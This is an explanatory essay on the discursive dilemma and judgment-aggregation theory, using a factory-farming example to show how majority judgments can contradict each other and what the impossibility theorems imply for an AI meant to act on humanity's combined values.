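# The discursive dilemma and the coherence of values drawn from many people

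## What is the discursive dilemma, and why does it matter for an AI built on many people's values?

The discursive dilemma arises when people vote on several linked questions and the majority's answers contradict each other, even though each voter's own answers are consistent. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Philosophers and economists have since built a field on it called judgment aggregation, which studies rules for turning individual judgments on linked propositions into collective ones. The problem also bears on a proposal from AI safety research to have a very powerful AI act on the values of humanity at large instead of values its makers wrote down.

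Three people and three propositions are enough to produce it. A proposition is a statement that a person or a group can accept or reject, and these three concern farm animals:

- P: Animal suffering counts morally.
- Q: The state may forbid profiting from suffering that counts morally.
- C: The state should ban factory farming.

All three people agree that C holds exactly when P and Q both hold. Person 1 accepts P and Q, and so accepts C. Person 2 thinks that animal suffering counts but denies that the state may forbid people to profit from it. Person 3 would give the state that power but does not think that animal suffering counts. Persons 2 and 3 therefore both reject the ban, but for different reasons.

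| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody here has made a mistake in reasoning. Two of the three people accept P, two accept Q, and two reject what P and Q together imply. These majority views conflict because persons 1 and 2 accept P, persons 1 and 3 accept Q, and only person 1 accepts both.

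P and Q are premises, propositions that people give as reasons, and C is the conclusion those reasons settle. The rule connecting them is called the doctrine, a term borrowed from law. The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, requires it to include each proposition's negation, so the agenda in the table consists of P, Q, C and their negations. A group's judgments are coherent when they are logically consistent, and complete when the group takes a side on every item. Under the agreed doctrine, the majority judgments in the table are complete but incoherent. The group could avoid the inconsistency by leaving some items undecided, such as Q, but then it would have no shared account of why it opposes the ban.

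### From the courtroom to any group that gives reasons

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, law professors at New York University, began with a complaint about legal theory. It described a lone judge, while appeal courts sit in panels. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, reached two conclusions about such panels. If each judge decides like cases alike, the panel will too. But judges who each hold a coherent view of the law need not produce a coherent body of law. (They asked more of coherence than freedom from contradiction: the rules had to follow from a limited number of general premises that fit together.)

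They imagined three judges with three theories of free speech, voting on whether to uphold separate bans on misleading advertisements, leaflets in public places and corporate participation in referendum campaigns. The panel upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two. It would rule the same way every time the cases came back, although no judge holds that combination of views.

Near its end, the article describes a case much closer to the farming table. A convicted defendant appeals on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and judge C accepts neither. If the panel votes ground by ground, each complaint fails by two to one and the conviction stands, yet two of the three judges believe the trial was defective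 and would reverse. Kornhauser and Sager found this result unfair to the defendant, though they granted that deciding issue by issue might keep the law on each issue more unified.

The name "doctrinal paradox" came later. Mongin traces it to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and corrects colleagues who cite the 1986 work. He is right about the name and the formal definition, but the 1986 appeal clearly shows the pattern. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) cites earlier versions by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952, and Mongin goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that the propositions a majority chooses can form an "inconsistent system".

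The example that made the problem famous dates from 1993, and Kornhauser and Sager (2004) restate it in *The Many as One*. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract, and the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Judge X finds both. Judge Y finds a breach but no valid contract, and judge Z finds a valid contract but no breach. The plaintiff wins if the judges vote issue by issue, because a majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but two of the three judges would rule for the defendant on the case as a whole. The votes follow the same pattern as in the farming table. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, advised courts in this position to face the conflict openly and hold a "metavote" on which way of counting to use.

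The contract case is invented, and Mongin remarks that the real cases Kornhauser and Sager studied are too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) nonetheless gives a real example, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an allegedly coerced confession called for a new trial. Under the doctrine, a new trial required both that the confession was coerced and that it affected the outcome. The paper also claims that this case originally motivated the study of judgment aggregation, but that cannot be quite right, because the Court decided it in 1991, five years after *Unpacking the Court* was published.

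Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem beyond the courts to a case that involves no statute or precedent. In his example, the employee-owners of a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the safety measure would work. One employee doubts the measure, another doubts the danger, and a third believes in both, so a majority affirms each reason but a majority also refuses the sacrifice. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because he saw it as a choice between options that each have a drawback, not as a strict paradox.

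The employees could vote on each premise by a show of hands and derive the conclusion from the results, which is a premise-based procedure. The pay sacrifice then goes through even though two out of three employees oppose it. Or they could use a conclusion-based procedure and vote only on the sacrifice, which they would reject even though most of them accept each reason for it. Pettit described this as a choice between collective rationality and responsiveness to individuals. A group is responsive in this sense when its judgment on each proposition follows its members' judgments on that proposition.

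Pettit added a version in which either of two reasons would suffice. The employees will install a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes the productivity claim, one believes the reassurance claim, and one believes neither. The group rejects each reason by two to one, yet two of the three want the clock. The criminal appeal of 1986 had the same form. Swapping every proposition for its negation turns this version into the earlier one. In the farming example, the three people think factory farming may continue if either P or Q is false. Each of those grounds has only one supporter, but two of the three conclude that it may continue. So a pollster could not avoid the conflict by asking about permissions instead of bans.

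### When the doctrine is also up for judgment

Mongin insists on distinguishing the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, though most writers treat the terms as synonyms. In the doctrinal paradox, the law supplies the doctrine, and the judges don't vote on it. The paradox is that deciding the case directly and deciding it through the issues can give different results. In a 2002 paper that gave the field its formal framework, Christian List and Pettit treated the doctrine as another proposition for the judges to accept or reject. The problem then becomes a contradiction within the group's own set of judgments, which can be stated without labelling some propositions premises and another the conclusion.

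In the farming example, let D be the proposition that C holds exactly when P and Q both hold. The agenda now has eight members. All three people accept D, so the majority accepts P, Q and D and rejects C, and these four judgments cannot all be correct. Reversing any one of them restores consistency. The group could accept the ban, decide that animal suffering does not count, or deny the state the power to act, and each change would overrule two people. It could also give up D, which would overrule everyone. Pettit noted some of these options when he observed that a group may keep its conclusion and revise a premise.

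Mongin thinks that the move has drawbacks in the law. He doubts that a legal doctrine always fits into a simple logical formula, or that judges should vote on it by the same rule as they vote on the facts. The doctrine may not even be a proposition, but a command or a rule. These are fair objections for a court, which receives most of its doctrine from statutes and earlier cases. They matter less for the values of a whole population, because no legislature has laid down for humanity how the moral standing of animals and the powers of the state combine to justify a ban. Someone might accept both P and Q and still oppose the ban because it would make food more expensive, and that person rejects D. The version with the doctrine on the agenda therefore seems the better model for values.

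A group's reasons and conclusions do not always need to match. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, which Patricia thinks is better at the bistro and Lisa at the rib house. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is nearby. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide to choose by food quality and then pick the rib house, but a direct vote on where to eat sends them to the bistro. The bistro is obviously the right choice, and the mismatch does not matter, because the friends are expressing preferences. On Kornhauser and Sager's account, each person has the final say over her own preferences, and two people can have opposed preferences without either being mistaken. But a judgment appeals to a standard beyond the speaker, so when two people's judgments conflict, at least one of them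 is wrong.

*Unpacking the Court* leans firmly towards treating moral values as judgments, because someone who holds that every human life has equal worth believes that a person who denies it is mistaken, not merely different. The paper also considers the opposing view, that values ultimately rest on choices that can't be argued for or against, and replies that claims about what follows from those choices would still be judgments. So in the farming example, a reader who regards P as a matter of taste must still admit that someone who accepts P, Q and the doctrine but rejects C has made a mistake.

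### Why designers of an AI would run into it

Giving a very powerful AI a written list of values is risky, because the list may contain errors and will omit things that people care about. Yudkowsky (2004) raised both objections in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and proposed that the AI work out what people want. This is a form of indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a process for finding the right values instead of listing them. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes this approach as handing the hard intellectual work to the AI.

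Yudkowsky's process starts from a distinction between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. He chose A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and a helper who knew the facts would not feel that giving him A had helped him. Extrapolated volition extends this idea to harder questions. It is what a person would want given specified improvements, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists as knowing more facts, weighing more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some gain in self-control. Yudkowsky's plan would extrapolate the volitions of all humankind and have the AI act where the results agree strongly enough.

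The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions go into the process. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, points out that the standard plan includes only humans now alive, and argues for including every being that can suffer. In the farming example, a purely human base gives the animals no say on P, and their suffering matters to the AI only so far as humans take it into account. Moret also cites Seth Baum's list of questions that designers must settle themselves and cannot leave to the AI: whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them into one view that guides the AI. The discursive dilemma arises when the views are combined, and a bigger base does not prevent it. Pettit observed that the pattern can arise in a group of any size. Each person in the table could stand for a third of humanity.

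Suppose that an AI took the majority's view on each proposition as its own. Like the panel of judges with its three free-speech cases, it could give the same answer whenever the same question came up. But it would contradict itself when it reasoned from its answers. From P, Q and the doctrine, it would derive a duty to promote a ban on factory farming, and from the vote on C, a duty not to promote one. In classical logic every proposition follows from a contradiction, so the AI could then derive any conclusion at all. In practice, its conduct would depend on which of the judgments it consulted, or on some further rule from its designers.

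That further rule matters because, as Kornhauser and Sager put it, the choice of voting protocol determines the outcome in paradoxical cases. Yudkowsky holds that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, yet a programmer who chose between polling humanity on the premises and polling it on the conclusion would decide the future of factory farming without voting on it. He partly answers this by treating his process as only a starting point, which the extrapolated people may replace with one they like better, much as judges might hold a metavote. But he also accepts that the initial process must be well defined before anyone can use it to answer a question, including whether to replace it, so some rule for combining views has to come first. Yudkowsky's own rule is not a simple majority vote, since it also weighs how strong and how settled people's wishes are, so the farming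 table points to a possible problem with his plan but doesn't refute it.

Conflicts of this kind may also be rare. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether they are a significant concern in practice. But an AI that acted for billions of people would need views on a great many linked questions, and a single conflict among them would make its aims inconsistent. The farming table proves that this can happen when an AI follows the majority on each proposition separately, and a series of impossibility theorems extends the problem to many other voting rules.

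## When do majority judgments contradict each other, and how often?

Majority judgments can contradict each other only when the propositions being voted on are logically connected, and only some connected propositions allow it. If a group votes on whether animal suffering counts and on whether income tax is too high, no combination of answers is contradictory, so the majority's answers can't be either.

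### Minimal inconsistent sets

In *Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss (2016) calls a set of propositions minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but the members of any smaller subset can. Once everyone accepts the doctrine, P, Q and not-C form such a set. Any two of them are compatible, since person 1 accepts P and Q, person 2 accepts P and not-C, and person 3 accepts Q and not-C. The farming agenda also contains conflicting pairs, such as C and not-P, but P, Q and not-C is its only minimally inconsistent set with three members.

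That one set alone makes the agenda unsafe. Majority voting yields consistent judgments from every combination of consistent individual views if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. Endriss credits the result to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, who published it in 2007. *Paradoxes*, a short web guide to the field, also credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List, and *The Condorcet set* also cites 1981 work by Barthélémy and Monjardet.

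If each person in a group is consistent, majorities cannot accept two propositions that contradict each other. Each majority would contain more than half of the group, so the two would share at least one person. That person would have to accept both propositions, which a consistent person cannot do.

Three majorities need not have anyone in common, and Endriss uses this to prove the other half. Suppose a minimal inconsistent set contains at least three propositions, and an odd-sized group is divided into three parts as equal as possible. For three of the propositions, each part rejects a different one and accepts the rest of the set. Each person is consistent, because leaving out any one proposition removes the contradiction. But each of the three propositions has the support of about two-thirds of the group, and everyone accepts any others, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent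 set. In the farming table, which is the smallest example, person 1 rejects not-C, person 2 rejects Q and person 3 rejects P.

Larger majorities can contradict each other when more propositions are involved. Suppose ten propositions cannot all be true together, but any nine can. If each tenth of the population rejects a different proposition and accepts the other nine, each proposition has 90% support even though the ten are contradictory. So overwhelming agreement on each question does not guarantee consistency when many questions are logically connected.

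Majority judgments can conflict in new ways when the doctrine D is also on the agenda. C, D and not-P are minimally inconsistent, yet a different group of three people can produce a majority for each. The first person accepts both premises, the doctrine and the ban. The second denies P, that animal suffering counts, but wants the ban to protect public health, and so rejects D. The third also denies P, but accepts D and opposes the ban. Two of the three therefore want the ban, two accept the doctrine, and two deny P. This could not happen if everyone accepted the doctrine, because every supporter of the ban would then accept P.

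Agendas that pass the test tend to be simple, such as a list of ever stronger measures: banning cages for hens, banning all factory farming, banning meat. Anyone who accepts one of these measures also accepts the weaker ones, so conflicts can arise only between pairs of judgments. An agenda fails if it includes a conclusion that depends on two separate reasons, or a conditional claim. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine experts judging three claims: greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050; if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free; and the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. Majorities can accept the first two claims and reject the third. Rankings also fail, because preferring a to b, b to c and c to a is a minimal inconsistent set of three. When majority preferences form such a cycle, the result is known as Condorcet's paradox, a much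 older problem that is a special case of inconsistent majority judgments.

The same problem can arise with numerical estimates. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the first figure times the second. Each expert's estimates are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since they imply a total of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion. Dietrich and List extend the size condition to such cases. The median rule can give inconsistent results whenever some minimal clash involves values for three or more variables.

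Checking in advance whether a long agenda is safe can also be impractical. Endriss reports that this is, in the worst case, at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

### How likely is a conflict?

An unsafe agenda only makes a conflict possible. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) asked how probable a conflict is. He published the revised analysis as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). He assumes that everyone accepts the doctrine, which leaves four consistent positions: accept both premises, accept only P, accept only Q, or accept neither. He also assumes that each person takes one of these positions independently at random, with the same probabilities for everyone.

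Suppose first that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the four positions. Three voters can then hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of positions. A conflict requires at least two votes for P, at least two for Q and no more than one for C. At least one voter must accept both premises, because otherwise the three voters would cast at most three of the four votes needed for P and Q. Only one can accept both, because two would give C a majority. Of the other two voters, one must therefore accept only P and the other only Q, so each of the three positions in the farming table is held by one voter. Three voters can be assigned to these positions in six ways, so the probability of a conflict is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

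In any group with an odd number of voters, P wins a majority with probability one-half, and so does Q. The two results are independent, because someone who accepts P is no more or less likely than anyone else to accept Q. Both premises therefore win with probability one-quarter. This quarter includes the harmless cases in which more than half of the voters accept both premises, since C then wins too. The probability of a conflict is therefore

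1/4 − Pr(more than half of the voters accept both premises).

For three voters the second term is 10/64, so the probability of a conflict is again 6/64. As the group grows, the share of voters who accept both premises tends towards one-quarter, so the second term shrinks towards zero and the probability of a conflict rises towards 25%. It reaches 21.6% with 11 voters and 24.9% with 31.

The equal probabilities are a mathematical convenience, and small departures from them change the result completely. Majority judgments contradict each other exactly when a majority accepts each premise but fewer than half the people accept both. By the law of large numbers, the proportions in a large group will closely match the probabilities from which its members' views come. As the group grows, the chance of a conflict therefore tends to 1 if those probabilities meet these conditions, and to 0 if they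 clearly fail any of them. The table gives some of List's calculations.

| Both premises | P only | Q only | Neither | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 11.3% | 71.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 21.6% | 99.9% | about 100% | 100% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 9.7% | 23.8% | 19.0% | 0% |
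| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 11.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% | 100% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 0% |

The last two rows differ by only two percentage points in the share of people who accept both premises. The odds of conflict are similar in both for a committee of three, but in a very large group conflict is certain in one and absent in the other. Among all of humanity, random variation would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend on how people's views are distributed.

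The published article also considers an "impartial anonymous culture", in which every possible tally of the four positions is equally likely. Under that assumption, a large group has a majority for each premise a quarter of the time. In half of those cases a majority also accepts both premises together, so the probability of a conflict is one in eight. This calculation is still based only on ignorance of what people believe, since nobody thinks every distribution of human opinion is equally likely.

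A more realistic guess starts from the support for each premise. If 60% of a large population accepts P, 60% accepts Q and the two views are unrelated, only 36% accepts both, so the majority contradicts itself by accepting each premise but rejecting the conclusion that both are true. If the premises have equal support, each needs more than about 71% (the square root of one-half) to avoid this. With ten unrelated premises, all required for the conclusion, each needs about 93%. List concludes that conflicts become easier to produce as the number of premises grows, but that holds only if a majority accepts every premise. If each of ten unrelated premises had an even chance of majority support, all ten would have it only about once in a thousand times. When the majority rejects even one premise, its rejection of the conclusion is consistent.

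In practice, people's views on P and Q are probably related. If 60% accept each premise, between 20% and 60% could accept both, and the conflict disappears once that share passes 50%. If everyone either accepts both premises or rejects both, no conflict can arise. List acknowledges that the chance of conflict depends heavily on how the views are related.

List also describes the problem in terms of competence, for questions that have correct answers. If both premises are true and each person judges each premise correctly with a probability above one-half but below 71%, independently of the other premise, a large group will get both premises right and the conclusion wrong. If either premise is false, the group will reject it and stay consistent. Dietrich and List prove that the chance of inconsistency vanishes in large groups if people are better than chance on every issue, including the conclusion.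 But someone who is right about each of two true premises 60% of the time is right about their conclusion only 36% of the time. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic".

According to List, if voters are mildly competent, majority cycles over three options (Condorcet's paradox) vanish in a large electorate, which fits the lack of well-documented cycles. But the same mild competence makes the discursive dilemma almost certain when both premises are true. So the rarity of cycles in real elections gives little reason to expect the dilemma to be rare.

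List's model gives everyone the same probabilities. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Ao Liu and Lirong Xia let people's underlying views differ and depend on one another in any way, provided that each person's vote also contains some independent random noise. With two premises that are both required for the conclusion, they find that the worst-case probability of a conflict either falls exponentially as the group grows or never drops below some fixed positive level. The exponential fall occurs, for example, if every voter has a 64% to 70% chance of accepting both premises. Liu and Xia confirmed the pattern with a million simulated votes per setting, which checks the mathematics but doesn't test it against human opinion.

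### When disagreement runs along one line

Majorities can also stay consistent on an unsafe agenda if people disagree in an orderly way. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls the relevant pattern unidimensional alignment. A group has it if its members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The line must be the same for every proposition, but the supporters may stand on the left for one and on the right for another. Here is a case with five people who all accept the farming doctrine:

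| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, 3–2 |
| Q | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No, 3–2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No, 3–2 |

The majority's judgments are the same as person 3's because person 3 stands in the middle. The people who accept a proposition form a block that starts at one end of the line, so they are a majority exactly when the block reaches the middle person. The majority's judgments therefore always match that person's and are just as consistent. With an even number of people, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and leaves a question open only when the vote on it is tied. List modelled the condition on Duncan Black's 1948 theorem about the median voter, which rules out majority cycles when preferences fit along a single line.

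Now suppose that persons 4 and 5 change their minds about Q and decide that the state may forbid profiting from suffering that counts morally, though they still think that animal suffering does not count. P keeps its majority of three to two and Q now wins by four to one, but C still loses by three to two, so the majority judgments conflict again. Person 3, the only one who rejects Q, stands between its supporters, and reordering the line would not solve the problem. The group now contains people who accept both premises, people who accept only P and people who accept only Q. Each of these three groups disagrees with the other two on one proposition, so each would need its own end of the line, which has only two.

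In the farming case, one person of each of these three kinds is enough to break the alignment, and a population of billions will surely contain them. Conflict is still not inevitable because, as List points out, alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If 70% of people accept both premises, 20% accept only P and 10% accept only Q, the population is not aligned, but its majority accepts both premises and the ban. A conflict arises only if the P-only and Q-only groups are large enough to give each premise a majority when most people do not accept both. The lines can also differ between subjects, such as farming and tax, as long as the subjects share no propositions or logical links.

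People can be aligned and still disagree about every proposition, as those at opposite ends of the five-person table do. Their disagreements need only fall along the same dimension, as voters' roughly do when one left–right scale predicts most of their opinions. Moral questions may fit that pattern less well, since a person can care deeply about animals and still distrust the state. Whether people would line up better if they knew more is a separate question.

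### Evidence from courts and referendums

Courts are a good place to look for real conflicts because judges publish their reasons as well as their rulings. The best-known case is *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). According to the official account in U.S. Reports, a fellow inmate offered to protect Fulminante from other prisoners if he told the truth about a rumour that he had murdered a child. Fulminante admitted the killing. The trial court allowed the confession as evidence, and he was sentenced to death. The Arizona Supreme Court found that the confession was coerced and held that precedent did not allow it to treat such an error as harmless.

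In the US Supreme Court, a majority found that the confession was coerced, and a majority found that using it had not been harmless. A new trial required both findings. Only a minority of the justices accepted both, so if each had voted on the outcome alone, following his or her own views on the issues, the conviction would have stood. This matches the pattern in the farming table, except that the justices also disagreed about whether a court may ever excuse a coerced confession as harmless. *Fifth Amendment-Harmless Error Analysis Applied to Coerced Confessions* (1992) notes that this was the first time the Court applied the harmless-error test to a coerced confession. If the test had not applied, coercion alone would have been enough for a new trial. The justices were therefore voting on part of the doctrine as well as on the premises, which brings the case closer to the version of the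 farming example with D on the agenda.

The evidence from referendums is suggestive but not conclusive, and List fairly calls it anecdotal. He cites a 1997 study by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker of three related environmental proposals on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. If everyone had voted at random, about one in eight would have chosen it. The result contained no contradiction, because the proposals did not logically constrain one another and nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on them. List argues that a conflict would have followed if voters had also been asked about the winning combination as a whole, which they would presumably have rejected.

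One court case and one near miss cannot show how often majorities contradict themselves, particularly since scholars chose the court case because it was paradoxical. Liu and Xia say data are scarce because many of the groups that judge linked propositions are bodies such as courts, which decide relatively few cases and often keep their deliberations private. List adds that common procedures can hide a conflict in people's views. If a panel votes only on the outcome, or only on the issues behind it, there is no record of what the majority thought about the other.

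Surveys could reach far more people, but they would have to ask each respondent about the doctrine as well as about P, Q and C. A poll that found majorities for P, for Q and against C would not be enough to show a conflict, because many respondents might reject the doctrine and see no connection between those answers. Published totals for P and Q alone would be even less informative, because 60% support for each premise is compatible both with a conflict and with none.

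## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Each impossibility theorem lists conditions that look reasonable for a rule that combines people's judgments, and proves that no rule, or only a very unattractive one, can meet them all. Together, the theorems rule out most hopes of always getting consistent results by replacing majority voting with another rule, such as one that requires a two-thirds majority, gives some members extra votes or sets a different threshold for each proposition.

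### The List–Pettit theorem

An aggregation rule takes everyone's judgments and returns the group's. List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 concerns four conditions on such a rule:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's judgments are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are always complete and consistent.
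- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Systematicity combines two conditions that later work separates. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition. Neutrality means that the same standard applies to every proposition, so if the same people accept P and Q, the group accepts both or neither.

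In a group with an odd number of members, majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. The theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions if the agenda contains P, Q and "P and Q". The farming agenda qualifies, because under the agreed doctrine C amounts to "P and Q".

Endriss gives a short proof. Take any odd number of people, n, with n at least three, and suppose they hold these views:

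| Position | Number of people | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | (n − 1)/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P only | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Q only | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | (n − 3)/2 | No | No | No |

P has (n − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2 supporters, and so does Q. The n − (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 people outside the top row all reject C, so P, Q and not-C have equal support. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-P, not-Q and C, which is also a contradiction.

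With three people, this is the example in the farming table. With 1,001 people, 500 accept both premises, 499 accept neither, and the remaining two cause the problem by each accepting a different premise. The proof does not depend on majority rule. A two-thirds rule also fails with 1,001 people, because no proposition on the agenda reaches the threshold and the group has no view on any of them.

In an even-sized group, the problem can arise with a single question. If half of the members accept P and half reject it, P and not-P have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The problem comes from the tie and doesn't depend on logical connections between questions. A convention that not-P wins ties would solve it, but the rule would no longer be neutral between P and not-P.

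Neutrality is the easiest condition to give up. A group might sensibly demand more support for banning an industry than for a claim about moral standing. Endriss notes that a rule that returns the same judgments whatever people think can meet every condition except neutrality, and a rule that copies one person can meet every condition except anonymity. Neither rule is useful in practice, but these examples don't show whether dropping both anonymity and neutrality would make a better rule possible.

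### When only a dictator remains

Franz Dietrich and List published a later theorem in 2007, and Dokow and Holzman (2010) proved a sharper form of it in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*. The theorem drops anonymity and replaces systematicity with independence alone, so a rule may weight people unequally and hold different propositions to different standards. It adds unanimity preservation, the requirement that if all members hold exactly the same judgments, the group adopts them. On the many agendas that are richly connected, the only rules that meet these conditions along with universal domain and collective rationality are dictatorships, in which the group's judgments are always those of one fixed person.

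"Richly connected" stands for two conditions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich 2016) reports that the 2007 paper proved them together sufficient for the result, and that Dokow and Holzman proved them also necessary.

An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. One proposition conditionally entails another if accepting the first forces a person to accept the second, given further judgments that would not settle the matter alone. For example, P conditionally entails C given Q and the doctrine.

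Pair-negatability is a much weaker condition. It requires at least one minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are replaced by their negations.

Dokow and Holzman's proof is easiest to follow on the farming agenda with the doctrine D included. A coalition can carry a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly the coalition's members accept it. Independence makes this well defined, because views on other propositions make no difference.

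Suppose a coalition can make the group accept P. Let everyone accept Q and D, let the coalition accept P and C, and let everyone else reject both. The group then accepts P because the coalition does, and Q and D because everyone does. It must also accept C, which follows from P, Q and D. Only the coalition accepts C, so the coalition can make the group accept C too. On a path-connected agenda, further steps like this one extend the coalition's power to every proposition, so neutrality follows without being assumed.

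Suppose such a coalition is split into two parts, S and T. Members of S accept Q but not P, members of T accept P but not Q, and everyone outside the coalition accepts both. All accept D, so members of S and T accept not-C. If neither part could carry anything alone, the group would accept P, because only S rejects it, and Q, because only T rejects it. It would also accept not-C, because the whole coalition does, and so would contradict itself. One of the two parts must therefore be able to carry everything alone. The full group can carry everything by unanimity, so repeated splitting leads to one person who prevails even when all the others disagree.

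That person might win alone but lose when others join in. Suppose that a coalition can carry everything but some larger coalition containing it cannot. Let the original members accept P only, the additional members neither premise, and everyone outside Q only, while all accept D and reject the ban. The group accepts P because the original members can carry it. It also accepts Q, because exactly the larger coalition rejects Q and that coalition cannot carry anything. Since everyone accepts D and rejects the ban, the group's judgments are again contradictory. This argument requires that people can reject both P and Q without inconsistency, which pair-negatability guarantees. Adding supporters to a winning coalition therefore never makes it lose, so the one person prevails on every question, whether or not others agree.

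### Which agendas the theorem covers

The dictatorship theorem does not apply to the original farming agenda, on which everyone takes the doctrine as given. Rejecting P forces a person to reject C, and rejecting C forces anyone who accepts Q to reject P, but no rejection on this agenda forces an acceptance, so the agenda is not path-connected.

One rule that works is to accept each of P, Q and C when everyone accepts it, and to reject it otherwise. Everyone accepts C exactly when everyone accepts P and everyone accepts Q, so the result is always consistent. The rule is also complete, independent and anonymous. But it violates neutrality, because one person can make the group reject a proposition while accepting it takes everyone, so the rule doesn't conflict with List and Pettit's theorem.

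Dokow and Holzman report that every permissible rule on this agenda has the same form, though some require unanimity only within a fixed part of the group. The alternative to a dictator is thus a set of people who each hold a veto. If everyone held a veto, the group in the farming table would reject P and Q, although two-thirds of its members accept each. Among billions of people, almost every proposition has a dissenter, so the rule would reject nearly everything. The rule cannot instead accept every proposition that has at least one supporter, because persons 2 and 3 by themselves would then commit the group to P and Q while both opposed the ban.

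The escape is also easily lost. All three people in the farming table accept "P or Q", but the unanimity rule rejects both P and Q. Dokow and Holzman show that only dictatorship remains if the group must also judge "P or Q". Dietrich (2016) requires the group to respect any agreement implicit in its members' judgments, even if it is not on the agenda. Dictatorship then follows on every agenda except those with at most two questions and those that form a nested list, such as a series of increasingly strong measures. However, this requirement is demanding, because the group's judgments must always match some member's in full, and if everyone ranks an option second, the group must too.

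The missing connections appear when people also judge the doctrine, D. D is false only if C and the conjunction of P and Q differ in truth value, so a person who rejects both D and P must accept C. Given D, C entails Q. Given D and not-C, Q entails not-P, which completes the loop. Similar steps link all eight propositions. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List confirm that agendas of this type are path-connected. The agenda is also pair-negatable, because replacing P and Q with not-P and not-Q makes the inconsistent set of P, Q, not-C and D consistent. Dictatorship is therefore the only rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

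The unanimity rule can produce inconsistent judgments here with only two people. One accepts D and rejects the rest, while the other accepts P and Q and rejects the rest. No proposition has unanimous support, so the group rejects all four. But if P, Q and C are all false, then C holds exactly when P and Q both hold, which makes D true.

That last step depends on reading the doctrine, D, as a material biconditional, which is true whenever its two sides are both true or both false. Dietrich and List warn in a footnote that their result does not cover a subjunctive reading, on which D also concerns what would follow if the facts were different. On that reading, a person can reject P, C and D together. She may think that animal suffering doesn't count and that the state should not ban factory farming, but also that the price of food would be a reason against a ban even if both premises were true.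 The group can then consistently reject all four propositions, and the unanimity rule works again.

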